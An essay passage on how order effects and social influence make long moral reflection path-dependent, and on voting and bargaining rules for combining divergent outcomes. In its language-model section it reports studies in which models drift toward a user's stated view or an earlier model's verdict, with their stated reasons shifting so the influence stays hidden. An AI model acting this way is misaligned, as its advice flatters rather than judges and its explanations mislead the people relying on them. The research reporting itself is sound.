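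Order effects would matter more for parallel reflection if they changed people's principles, since someone who reflects for years will probably rely more on principles than on first reactions to stories. The evidence that they do is mixed. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order affected how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. With one order 62% accepted it, and with the other 46% did. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference well within chance. But philosophers' views on another principle, that it is worse to harm someone face to face, did depend on whether they had read Push or Drop. The effect of order on verdicts is better established. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports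 that later studies have confirmed it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their results surprising, but they still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose articles helped make the trolley problem famous, would have judged the cases differently if she had seen them in another order. Someone who has worked on a problem for decades has seen the cases in many orders and may have reconsidered their early reactions. If the effect does disappear for such people, it takes far more than 98 seconds of thought.

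### Listeners and voters in separate worlds

In a reflection that contains a whole society, accidents can also arise because people notice what others think. Measuring this effect requires running the same society more than once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

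Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who chose independently. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. In every world where people could see download counts, the popular songs were further ahead of the unpopular ones than among people who chose independently.

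The researchers then made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity. This widened the gap between hits and failures within each world and made the worlds differ more from one another. Someone in a single world would have seen a strong and growing consensus about which songs were good, with no way to tell that it was partly an accident. MacAskill's ten billion people in one long debate would be in the same position.

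*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to political and cultural opinions, which are closer to morality than musical taste is. In the first experiment, 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans responded to 20 statements on subjects such as robot lawyers, great books and group loyalty. Macy and colleagues had chosen statements on which the parties had no strong positions yet. Participants in eight of the ten worlds saw which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, while those in the other two did not.

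Without this information, the parties didn't differ significantly on any statement. With it, they moved apart by 21 to 29 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 points in the independent worlds. The parties often swapped sides between worlds, which suggests that these gaps didn't come from a clash of deep values, even though they could look like one. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more favourable party in some worlds and Republicans in others. When Macy's team compared the eight worlds two at a time, the party more favourable to a statement changed in 49% of comparisons, about as often as expected by chance.

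Which opinions went together also varied from world to world. In two worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to believe that life will be better in a hundred years, but in another world they were more likely to. A thoughtful person in any of these worlds could probably have explained why the two opinions naturally go together or conflict.

The results depended a lot on who answered first. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to respond to a statement was a good predictor of the gap among everyone who responded later (correlation 0.67). Leaving out the first hundred people hardly changed the correlation.

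In the second experiment, before giving their own opinion, 2,310 people had to choose the best explanation for their party's position and predict which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance to win $100 if they were right. Macy's team expected this to strengthen the crowd's influence, but the influence weakened. The first ten people's answers now predicted the later gap between the parties less well (0.42), and the statement's own appeal to each party, as measured in the independent worlds, predicted it better (0.69). Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks shifted attention from what others had said to the statement itself. If so, asking people in a run to explain a view before they adopt it might make the outcome depend less on who happens to speak first.

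The experiment probably exaggerates how arbitrary familiar moral opinions are, because Macy and colleagues avoided issues on which people had settled views. They accept that religious and ideological commitments shape opinions on matters such as abortion. Their results apply better to new questions, such as who should own land on other planets, where few people have a view yet and people look to their own side for one.

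### Whether early accidents last

The accidents of a long reflection's first few days don't matter much if the reflection eventually corrects them. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that groups usually do correct them. In his example, only 15% of people would choose option A over option B if they knew nothing about other people's choices, but 95% of the first group choose it by accident. If the next group's choices fall halfway between that 15% and the 95% they see, 55% of them choose A. If all the groups are the same size, the third group sees that 75% of earlier people chose A, and 45% of the third group choose it. The share falls to 40% in the fourth group and continues to fall towards 15%.

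For the accident to last, each new group must choose A at least as often as the people before it did. Van de Rijt examined six earlier studies and found that social influence was too weak to make this happen. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, several actors gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and participants then repeated it 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, this fell to 9%. A single dissenter inside a run may therefore make everyone else much less likely to conform.

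The effects in the music experiments also looked less permanent. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, gave 12,207 people false information that reversed the songs' apparent popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt's reanalysis of the music data found that the mismatch between popularity and quality shrank during the experiments and seemed to be still shrinking when they ended. He then ran a longer experiment that again gave the worse option an early lead, but the better option took a stable lead in every trial.

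To test this objection, Macy and colleagues compared the first, middle and last thirds of their participants. They found no sign that the worlds were becoming more alike, though they could not rule out that this would happen later. They think their results differed from those of the music experiment because participants saw different information. In the music worlds, each person who ignored the charts slightly changed the numbers the next person saw, and these small changes added up. Macy's participants saw only which party was ahead, so one dissenter could change what the next person saw only when the parties were nearly tied. On many moral questions, people likewise know which side their friends are on but not how many of them have doubts.

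Van de Rijt's argument also assumes that people can easily find the unpopular option and that nobody punishes them for choosing it. Moral dissenters often lose friends or jobs, and when one school of thought dominates the universities, its members choose which books students read. A run in which people can dissent without being punished should recover from early accidents more reliably than one in which they can't.

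Even a full recovery would have limited value, because van de Rijt defines the "better" option as the one that at least half the people would choose without knowing anyone else's choice. That standard is sensible for songs, but for Aristotle's Athenians it would mean that people went back to defending slavery after a few eloquent opponents had opened the debate.

### Language models in debate and conversation

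Researchers can test order and influence together on language models, using moral questions, thousands of times. The results matter mainly for designs like Leike's, in which models stand in for people. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the dilemmas on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then spent up to four rounds debating who was to blame. The researchers ran more than 30,000 debates, including later ones with other models.

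In the parallel debates, two models answered separately and, if they disagreed, answered again after seeing each other's answers. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%. From these debates alone, GPT-4.1 would seem stubborn.

In the sequential debates, where the second model saw the first one's answer before giving its own, GPT-4.1 became the most compliant of the three models. When another model had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds that GPT-4.1 would give the same verdict rose about ninefold. For Claude, the odds hardly changed. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of dilemmas when Claude answered first, but on only 40% when GPT-4.1 answered first. In the parallel debates, where neither had seen the other's answer, they agreed on 66%. So when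 Claude answered first, about a quarter of the dilemmas produced a first-round agreement that probably would not have occurred if the models had answered separately.

When all three models spoke in turn, they reached agreement on virtually every dilemma, but the verdict depended on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group cleared the person who asked in over 70% of cases. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Someone who saw the results for only one order might have found the near-unanimity convincing.

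Telling the models to value consensus as much as the correct verdict made them change their answers more often in parallel debates, but they didn't agree any more often. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, changed its verdict more than any other model and also failed to reach agreement most often. Participants in a reflection can therefore revise their verdicts often without moving closer to agreement, since they may be swapping verdicts with each other.

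Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once, so a rerun might give a different result for any particular dilemma, although the averages over 1,000 dilemmas should be fairly reliable. All the models they used are now out of date.

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these four too. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas, such as whether a guest should expose a resort's unethical practices. In each conversation, a simulated user gave one reason for acting and one against, and eventually asked what to do. Another model scored the advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

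Reversing the order of the two reasons changed whether the model recommended acting in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. On average the models leaned towards whichever reason came last, but this was significant only when the user gave the reasons in separate messages. Within one message, order made little difference to the average advice. Giving the same two reasons in two messages instead of one also changed the recommendation in 10% to 24% of cases. A designer could therefore reduce one kind of path dependence by giving a simulated person all the arguments at once, but that would make the simulation less like a person reading books.

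These models also favor what they read later, while Anna gives extra weight to whatever she reads first. A model asked to play her may follow the second book where she would have followed the first. Its endpoints would vary with reading order, as hers do, but nearly every individual prediction could be wrong.

Small talk about the weather did not change the models' advice, while a relevant new fact usually did. But when the user first said what they thought they should do, GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models moved towards that view by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average, and by as much as 75% in single cases. Claude did not move significantly. Tennant and colleagues found that the models' reasons shifted along with their verdicts, so reading the explanations may not reveal that the user's opinion influenced the advice. They used settings that make a model's answers less random, but they ran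 each version only once, so some of the reversals they attribute to order could be chance. Repeating each version, which separated the effect of order from chance in Chloe's runs, would show how many.

In *When Models Choose the Question*, Hong and Yoon (2026) let the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, choose the questions, which researchers had chosen in the experiments above. Groups of simulated participants read a chapter of *Nous*, a philosophical novel for children about an intelligent giraffe who wonders how she should live. Each participant proposed a question, and the group discussed the proposals, voted for one and agreed on an answer. Hong and Yoon instructed most participants to take an extreme position on a trait from Aristotle's ethics, such as too much or too little anger. They ran this process 576 times, using nine chapters, two models and many combinations of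 traits.

The participants' first questions took many forms, but discussion often turned them into choices between two options. The share of such questions rose by 45 percentage points, and they made up 69% of the questions that groups finally chose. In the three chapters the researchers analysed closely, the groups also concentrated on passages that state a philosophical problem explicitly, and made less use of events left open to interpretation. Even participants with opposite values discussed the issues the novel emphasised. If Anna's hundred runs all use the same ten texts, they may consider much the same questions even when her age and the reading order vary. It would be worth giving some runs a different reading list.

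### What longer reflection might change

All of this evidence comes from brief tasks or from simulations. Philosophers told to reflect typically spent a minute and a half on their first story, and Tennant's conversations lasted at most five turns. The experiments show that order and other people's opinions can change verdicts, including experts' verdicts, but nobody has measured whether the changes persist after years of informed thought.

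More time to reflect could make the starting point matter less or more. Someone who condemned flipping the switch in the trolley problem because they had just read the version about pushing someone may eventually notice the influence and reconsider. Van de Rijt's groups also recovered from a bad start when he gave them longer. But an early verdict can affect which books a person reads next, whom they talk to and which objections they take seriously, so a small difference could become a large one over ten years. Freivogel's agents could revise every opinion they had, and most pairs with different starting points still ended with different opinions.

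The two attempts to make people think harder also had different results. Asking participants to explain their party's position seems to have weakened the influence of the crowd, but asking philosophers to consider both sides didn't reduce the effect of the order of the stories. Reflection may reduce conformity more than it reduces order effects, or the result may depend on exactly what people are asked to do.

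A university could run a longer test now, without simulated minds. It could randomly assign the order in which several hundred students take two ethics courses, one taught by a utilitarian and one by a critic of utilitarianism. It could ask all the students the same practical questions at the end of the second course and again five years later. If the two groups still differed after five years, that would be much better evidence of lasting path dependence than anything now available.

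## Combining the endpoints by voting

Anna can write only one will. If the runs reach different endpoints, somebody has to turn those into a decision, and the obvious way is to count them. In the invented example with five people, 45 of the 100 runs ended in view A, 35 in B and 20 in C. Suppose every run also ranked three options when answering the closing questions: leave everything to strangers (X), leave everything to the sister (Y), or divide the money equally (Z).

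| Endpoint | Runs | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | X | Z | Y |
| B | 35 | Y | Z | X |
| C | 20 | Z | Y | X |

Under plurality voting, the option with the most first places wins, which is X with 45. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and moves its votes to the next choice. Z is eliminated and its 20 votes go to Y, which then beats X by 55 to 45. If the options are compared two at a time, Z wins, beating X by 55 to 45 and Y by 65 to 35. Z also wins the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second. It has 120 points, while X and Y have 90 each.

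The same hundred reflections can therefore support any of three wills, depending on the voting rule. Z's result varies because few runs rank it first and none ranks it last, and plurality counts only first places. The organisers should fix the voting rule, too, as part of the design before they see any results.

### Who gets a vote

The totals of 45, 35 and 20 come from giving all five people 20 runs each. Suppose the organisers had instead given 40 runs each to Ben and Anna, who mostly favour strangers, and that the extra runs split in the same proportions as the first ones. A then has 78 of the 140 runs, which gives X an outright majority, so X wins under plurality, in the runoff and in every pairwise contest. Z still wins the Borda count, by 163 points to 156, but with 60 runs each for Ben and Anna, X wins that too, by 222 to 206. Nobody has changed their mind and no new argument has come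 up. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers of an AI don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else, but in practice whoever decides how many runs each person gets has a larger vote.

A count of runs therefore depends on the designer's sampling as well as on the reflections. The simplest fix is to give each starting person one vote and divide it among their runs. The totals then return to 45%, 35% and 20%, however many runs each person gets. Dividing the vote works better than giving all of it to the person's most common endpoint. Under the second method, Ben and Anna would vote for A, David and Elif would vote for B, and Chloe, whose runs reach A and B equally often, would give half a vote to each. X, Y and Z would then tie in the Borda count and in every pairwise contest, and view C would get no votes even though a fifth of the runs reached it.

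When votes are weighted by person, the designer can influence the result by choosing whom to recruit. Replacing Elif with a second person whose runs come out like Ben's would raise A from 45% to 62%. Copying people would make the result even easier to influence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom expect conscious digital minds to become far more numerous than humans, according to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, because people can create AIs much faster than they can have children. If every such mind had a vote, whoever made the most minds would win. Anna and all her copies could share a single vote, which would remove the incentive to make more of them. But copies who have led different lives for forty years have some claim to votes of their own, and it is hard to say when that claim begins.

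One could also give one vote to each distinct endpoint, however many runs reached it. A, B and C would then have a third of the vote each. Z would win both pairwise contests by two to one. It would also win the Borda count, with 4 points against 3 for Y and 2 for X. Extra runs by Ben would make no difference, but a view reached by one run in a thousand would count as much as one reached by 900. The result would also depend on what counts as distinct. If half the A runs would give to a malaria charity and half to famine relief, somebody could count these as two endpoints, and the A runs would then have two votes out of four.

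Social media companies face a similar problem when a campaign posts thousands of near copies of one message. If every post counts equally, adding ℓ similar messages to a feed of n posts gives the campaign ℓ/(n + ℓ) of the attention, which approaches 100% as ℓ grows. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes a way to make near copies share their weight without drawing a sharp line between a copy and an original. The method links messages that are within a given distance of each other. Messages that are linked to each other and have all their other links in common form a group. Every group gets the same weight, which its members share equally. The method then averages each message's weight over a range of distances.

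For example, three endpoints might give strangers 100%, 95% and 0% of the money, and the distances might range evenly from 0 to 50 percentage points. At distances below 5 points, the endpoints form three groups and get a third of the weight each. At distances of 5 points or more, the first two form one group, so the weights are 25%, 25% and 50%. Averaging over all the distances gives about 26%, 26% and 48%. If the second endpoint were 60% instead of 95%, it would be less similar to the first, and the weights would be about 32%, 32% and 37%.

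*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) instead weights each alternative by the share of all possible alternatives that lie closest to it. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the endpoints at 100%, 95% and 0% would get weights of 2.5%, 50% and 47.5%. The two nearly identical views would then have very different weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) found this fault in this kind of method in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. Their own approach avoids it but leaves the measure of distance to the user, so whoever decides how to measure the distance between moral views still influences the vote.

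There is also a more basic reason not to use these methods on endpoints. If 45 runs that had no contact reach the same view from different starting points, their convergence is evidence, and treating them as copies of one message discards it. It makes more sense to discount similar starting points. A newcomer much like Ben would share Ben's vote, while two very different people who agreed would each keep a full vote. Someone would still have to judge how alike two people are, but could do so before anyone knew their endpoints.

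### The case for the Borda count

The most developed arguments about which rule to use come from work on moral uncertainty, where a person has some confidence in several moral theories and has to act anyway. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) treat each theory as a voter, weighted by the person's confidence in it. The same rules can combine runs if each view is weighted by the share of runs that reach it, although a view that 45% of runs reach need not have a 45% chance of being true.

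They reject plurality because of cases like Julia's. She is a judge who is almost sure that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She has 35% confidence in a theory that ranks conviction first, 34% in one that ranks a retrial first, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first. Conviction wins under plurality, although Julia is certain that a retrial is at least second best. They think this certainty should outweigh conviction's lead of one percentage point. In Anna's example, equal division is in the same position as the retrial.

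A worse fault of instant runoff is that an option can lose because it gains support. Suppose 39 runs rank X > Y > Z, 35 rank Y > Z > X, and 26 rank Z > X > Y. Z is eliminated first, and X beats Y by 65 to 35. If ten of the 35 runs then move X from last place to first, so that they rank X > Y > Z, Y is eliminated first and Z beats X by 51 to 49.

Many voting theorists prefer rules that choose the option that beats every other option head-to-head, if there is one. MacAskill and colleagues object that under such rules, extra support for a view can make the result worse by that view's own standards. Their example has four options and five moral views, each held with some fraction of confidence. Here, the number of runs that support each view replaces that fraction.

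| Ranking | Runs at first | Runs later |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S | 5 | 5 |
| S, P, Q, R | 3 | 3 |
| S, P, R, Q | 3 | 3 |
| Q, R, S, P | 4 | 4 |
| R, S, Q, P | 1 | 5 |

No option beats all the others, so the rule needs another way to pick a winner. A common method is to choose the option whose worst defeat is smallest. With 16 runs that is S, whose worst defeat is 10 to 6 against R. Four more runs then finish, all with the last ranking in the table. S now loses to R by 14 to 6, while Q loses no contest by more than 11 to 9, so Q wins. All four new runs ranked S above Q, yet adding them changed the winner from S to Q. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule of this type has the same fault in some cases. The fault is awkward for parallel reflection because organisers are likely to add runs whenever a result looks uncertain.

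The Borda count avoids all of these problems, and MacAskill and colleagues recommend it for theories that only rank options. Its weakness is that the result depends on which options are listed. In the set of 140 runs, Z narrowly beat X. Suppose the questionnaire splits X into a malaria charity and famine relief, and every run ranks the two equally. To handle ties, MacAskill and colleagues give an option a point for every option below it and take one away for every option above it. On this scoring, Z leads X by 46 to 32 before the split. Afterwards, the two new options have 32 each, but Z drops to 30, because the additional option is above Z in 78 rankings and below it in 62.

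They solve this by giving each option a size, so that the two halves of X together count for as much as X did. But somebody has to set the sizes, and the sizes don't help when an option drops out. In another of their examples, a manager chooses between three job applicants. The Borda count favours one, but if a second withdraws, the third beats the original winner by 60 to 40. They are unsure how serious this problem is, but it at least gives organisers a reason to fix the list of options early and to check whether the winner changes when they remove a loser.

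MacAskill and colleagues don't worry about tactical voting, because a moral theory, unlike a person inside a run, cannot lie about its ranking. If the people in only eight of the 78 runs that favour strangers dishonestly ranked equal division last instead of second, X would win the Borda count by 156 to 155. People should therefore give their rankings without knowing where the other runs ended, and preferably without knowing the voting rule.

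### Variance voting

Rankings leave out how much better one option is than another. Moral theories often provide this information, but without a common unit, so a 10 on one theory's scale may mean more or less than a 10 on another's. MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting for such cases. The method subtracts each view's average score from its score for every option, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread. This gives every view the same spread, so none has more influence just because its scale has larger numbers.

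In the original example, the runs might have scored the options like this:

| Endpoint | Runs | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 35 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The rankings haven't changed, but A and B now regard an equal division as nearly as bad as their last choice. Rescaling turns A's scores for X, Y and Z into 1.41, −0.82 and −0.59, B's into −0.82, 1.41 and −0.59, and C's into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Multiplying each score by the number of runs that reached that endpoint and adding the results gives about 10 for X, 13 for Y and −23 for Z. Y wins, so the sister gets the money, and Z, which won the Borda count, comes last.

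The philosopher Ted Lockhart earlier proposed giving every theory the same best score and the same worst score, as when every voter rates candidates from 0 to 10. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this gives too much power to theories that sort acts into just two groups. In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, the lower being 10 billion lives of agony, and 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the theories' extremes are matched across all possible choices, lying to a murderer at the door counts as equally bad as those 10 billion lives. Sophie would have to tell the truth even if her confidence in the absolute rule were far below 1%.

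One argument for variance voting is geometric. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on a decision, so one can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory that scores all options equally. With a finite number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so theories have equal influence when their scores have the same standard deviation. The argument applies only if there is no fact about which view has more at stake. If Anna finishes one run convinced that the choice hardly matters and another convinced that lives depend on it, equalising the standard deviations would erase a difference that she might want to keep.

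### Trusting a run on some options only

Organisers may trust a run more on some options than on others, for instance if Chloe studied charities carefully but hardly thought about family. Szabo and Modgil (2025) show in *Accounting for Context* that weights that vary by option can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every view ranks one option above another, the combined ranking must too.

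In one example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin and the right room an unconscious patient. One moral theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and another scores them 4 and 3. For the left room, the first theory has 60% of the weight and the second has 40%, so the room gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right room, the first theory depends on predictions that the robot is too slow to make well, while the second applies a simple rule about saving lives. The weights there become 13% and 87%, so the room gets 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot goes right, although both theories favour the left.

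Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses a pattern that holds within each of them. But the reversal depends on the second theory's larger numbers. If we subtract 3 from both its scores, it still favours the left room by 1, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. Unless the theories share a meaningful zero, the robot's choice depends on an arbitrary feature of the scales. It is safer to give a run one weight for the whole decision, and to lower that weight if part of the reflection was poor.

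### Runs that judge each other

Letting the runs grade each other's legitimacy might seem to take the weights out of the designer's hands. Suppose each view divides one point among the three views as follows:

| Judge | Grade for A | Grade for B | Grade for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If all three judges start with equal weight, A receives an average of 0.37, B 0.33 and C 0.30. Using these averages as the judges' new weights raises A to 0.39, and after further rounds the weights settle at about 0.43, 0.30 and 0.26. Any other starting weights lead to the same final weights, so it no longer matters how many runs reached each view.

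A leads only because its vote for itself counts. If we remove the grades that views give themselves and rescale each view's remaining grades to add up to 1, the stable weights are 0.28, 0.39 and 0.33, and A falls from first to last. Counting self-votes also rewards dogmatism. If A gave itself 0.9 and halved its grades for the others, its weight would rise from 0.43 to 0.61 even though the other views' grades for it stayed the same.

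Banning self-votes doesn't solve the problem either, because a view can split. If A becomes two almost identical views that give each other the 0.8, while B and C divide their grades for A between the two, the pair gets a combined weight of 0.66. Somebody has to decide whether to count the pair as one view or two, and letting the runs decide leads back to Carlsmith's regress of procedures for choosing procedures. The grades are probably more useful as information than as weights. If the B runs give A only 0.2, the organisers can ask why, and may learn that the A runs overlooked a promise to the sister.

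### Demanding more agreement for some decisions

A designer can also refuse to name a winner when the runs are too divided. Yudkowsky's original rules for coherent extrapolated volition work this way. They count strength and clarity as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might not prevail against a strong and clear preference of 10%. They also make it easier to block agreement than to create it, and require more agreement to bring about a specific outcome than to prevent one. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that people's distant future selves place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait.

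Yudkowsky set no thresholds. If the organisers required 80% of first places before Anna did anything irreversible, none of the three wills would come close. She might instead put the money in a trust that could later go to strangers, to her sister or to both. This caution is clearly attractive for a decision such as settling other planets, because a civilisation can usually still go after waiting a century but may be unable to undo the move once it has gone.

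But waiting can also decide who gets the money. If Anna puts off writing a will and dies, the law in many countries gives her money to close relatives. Her sister may then inherit everything, an outcome that ranked first in only 35 runs. A trust prevents that, but strangers whom the money would have saved may die in the meantime. If the money can achieve 2% less with each year of delay, it can achieve about 18% less after ten years, and the eventual decision has to be about 22% better to make up for it.

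A high threshold for action also protects the status quo. Suppose 70 out of 100 reflections in ancient Athens had concluded that slavery must end. If abolition counts as an action that needs 80% support, the other 30 could delay it indefinitely. But one could equally describe abolition as preventing further enslavement, which by Yudkowsky's standard should need less agreement. The rule gives opposite answers depending on how the question is worded, so whoever words it can choose the outcome.

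Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky also worried that his rules might create so much inertia that people could never agree on large improvements to the programmers' first attempt. A rule requiring compromise would be especially hard to abolish if people had to compromise to do it. He therefore demoted the rules to something people might later choose to live under, and would include them in the starting procedure only if they didn't cause this inertia.

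Organisers who want a similar safeguard could make waiting a separate option on the ballot, with an end date and an estimate of the losses it would cause. Anna's runs would then rank "keep the money in trust for five years" against the three wills, and runs that concluded people would die because of the delay could rank it last.

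## Combining the endpoints by bargaining or a moral parliament

A vote on one question records what each run prefers, but not how much that question matters to the run compared with others. Suppose Anna has savings and also owns the house her sister lives in. Sixty runs conclude that everything should go to strangers, and forty that everything should go to her sister. The savings are worth far more than the house, so the first group gives the savings 9 points out of 10 and the house 1. The second group gives the house 9 points, because the sister would otherwise lose her home, and the savings 1. If the runs vote on the two questions separately, strangers get both, so the first group scores 10 and the second scores 0. If strangers get the savings and the sister keeps the house, both groups score 9.

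Philosophers call such an exchange moral trade. The majority loses one point and the minority gains nine. But the majority can win both votes without trading, so it has no reason to agree unless the minority has some bargaining power. A formula from bargaining theory can provide that power, and so can an imaginary parliament in which every minority has some chance of winning.

### The Nash solution

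Bargaining theory deals with parties who would all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. The "disagreement point" is what each of them gets if they fail to agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. A later version raises each gain to the power of the party's weight:

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × …

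Here u is a party's score for the agreement, d is its score at the disagreement point, and w is its weight. The weights add up to 1. If failing to agree would leave both of Anna's groups with 0, the trade gives 9⁰·⁶ × 9⁰·⁴ = 9, while leaving everything to strangers gives 10⁰·⁶ × 0⁰·⁴ = 0. The product is zero whenever any party gains nothing, so if some agreement would benefit everyone, the formula never selects one that gives a minority no gain.

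Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, applied this formula to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories are the parties, and the person's confidence in each theory is its weight. They point out two advantages, which also apply to runs. First, the formula needs no common unit. If the second group multiplied all its scores by 100, every product would rise by the same factor and the same agreement would win. Second, splitting one view into two identical ones doesn't change the result, so an organiser can't strengthen an endpoint by listing it twice. A view with weight 0.6 contributes g⁰·⁶ to the product, where g is its gain, and two identical views with weight 0.3 each together contribute g⁰·³ × g⁰·³, which is the same.

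### How the disagreement point moves the result

In the invented set of 100 runs, views A, B and C have weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Bargainers can divide money in any proportion, so an equal division no longer needs its own place on the list. Let Z instead stand for a free clinic that the sister wants to open for poor patients. The C runs, which wanted to respect both claims, like the clinic best. If all the money went to one use, the scores would be:

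| View | Weight | X: strangers | Y: sister | Z: clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

The score for a split is the average of the scores for each option, weighted by its share of the money. If half the money goes to strangers and half to the clinic, A's score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

Suppose first that if the talks fail, nobody gets anything and all three scores are zero. Giving everything to the clinic produces gains of 0.6, 0.6 and 1, and a weighted product of about 0.66. Moving 1% of the money from the clinic to strangers raises A's gain by about 0.7% and lowers B's and C's by 1% each. Multiplied by the weights, that is a rise of about 0.3% against a fall of 0.55%, so the product goes down. Moving 1% to the sister lowers it too. The product has only one peak, so larger changes don't help either, and all the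 money goes to the clinic.

Now suppose that if the talks fail, a lottery picks one view to decide where all the money goes, and each view's chance of being picked equals its weight. A's supporters would then have a 45% chance of scoring 1 and a 20% chance of scoring 0.6, for an expected score of 0.57. The expected score would be 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.47 for B and 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.305 for C. Giving everything to the clinic would beat the lottery by 0.03 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.695 for C. A's supporters have almost nothing to lose if the talks fail, so their bargaining position is strong.

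If strangers get a share x and the clinic gets the rest, the gains are 0.03 + 0.4x for A, 0.13 − 0.6x for B and 0.695 − x for C. The weighted product is highest when x is about 0.08, so strangers get about 8% of the money and the clinic 92%. Compared with giving the clinic everything, A's gain roughly doubles to 0.062, while B's falls to 0.082 and C's to 0.615.

A third possibility is that Anna dies without a will and the law gives everything to her sister. B's score is then already 1, so no agreement can improve on it and B's supporters can refuse every offer.

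| If the talks fail | Scores for A, B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets anything | 0, 0, 0 | All to the clinic |
| A lottery follows the weights | 0.57, 0.47, 0.305 | 8% to strangers, 92% to the clinic |
| The law gives the sister everything | 0, 1, 0.3 | All to the sister |

All three rows use the same runs, weights and scores, so the fallback alone determines whether the sister gets all of the money or none. Whoever chooses the fallback therefore has about as much power as whoever chooses a voting rule.

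When two companies negotiate, there is usually a fact about what will happen if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that no such fact exists for theories that "bargain" only as a metaphor. They consider using each theory's worst available outcome, the weighted lottery, or something outside the bargain, such as doing nothing, but find none of these uniquely compelling. Parallel runs sometimes have a real fallback, such as inheritance law in Anna's case. But the legislature wrote that law without knowing about her reflections, and it is hard to see why it should determine their combined conclusion.

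### Problems with the formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the bargaining formula with the main alternative, which multiplies each theory's score by the person's confidence in that theory and adds up the results. Variance voting, from the previous section, is one version of this alternative. They think the bargaining formula is good at finding compromises. If one option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.7 on both, the formula picks the third whenever the first theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7.

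Another advantage of Nash bargaining is that options nobody should take seriously needn't affect the result. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Abdullah chooses between grants for cash transfers, leaflets promoting veganism and the eradication of a disease. A fourth applicant then proposes to inject rats with one randomly chosen chemical after another in the hope of curing migraine. This proposal shouldn't change how he ranks the other three. Under the Nash formula it doesn't, provided the disagreement point stays the same. Under variance voting it can, because such a bad option changes the spread of the scores. But they concede that the advantage is small, since one can also calculate the variance without the hopeless options.

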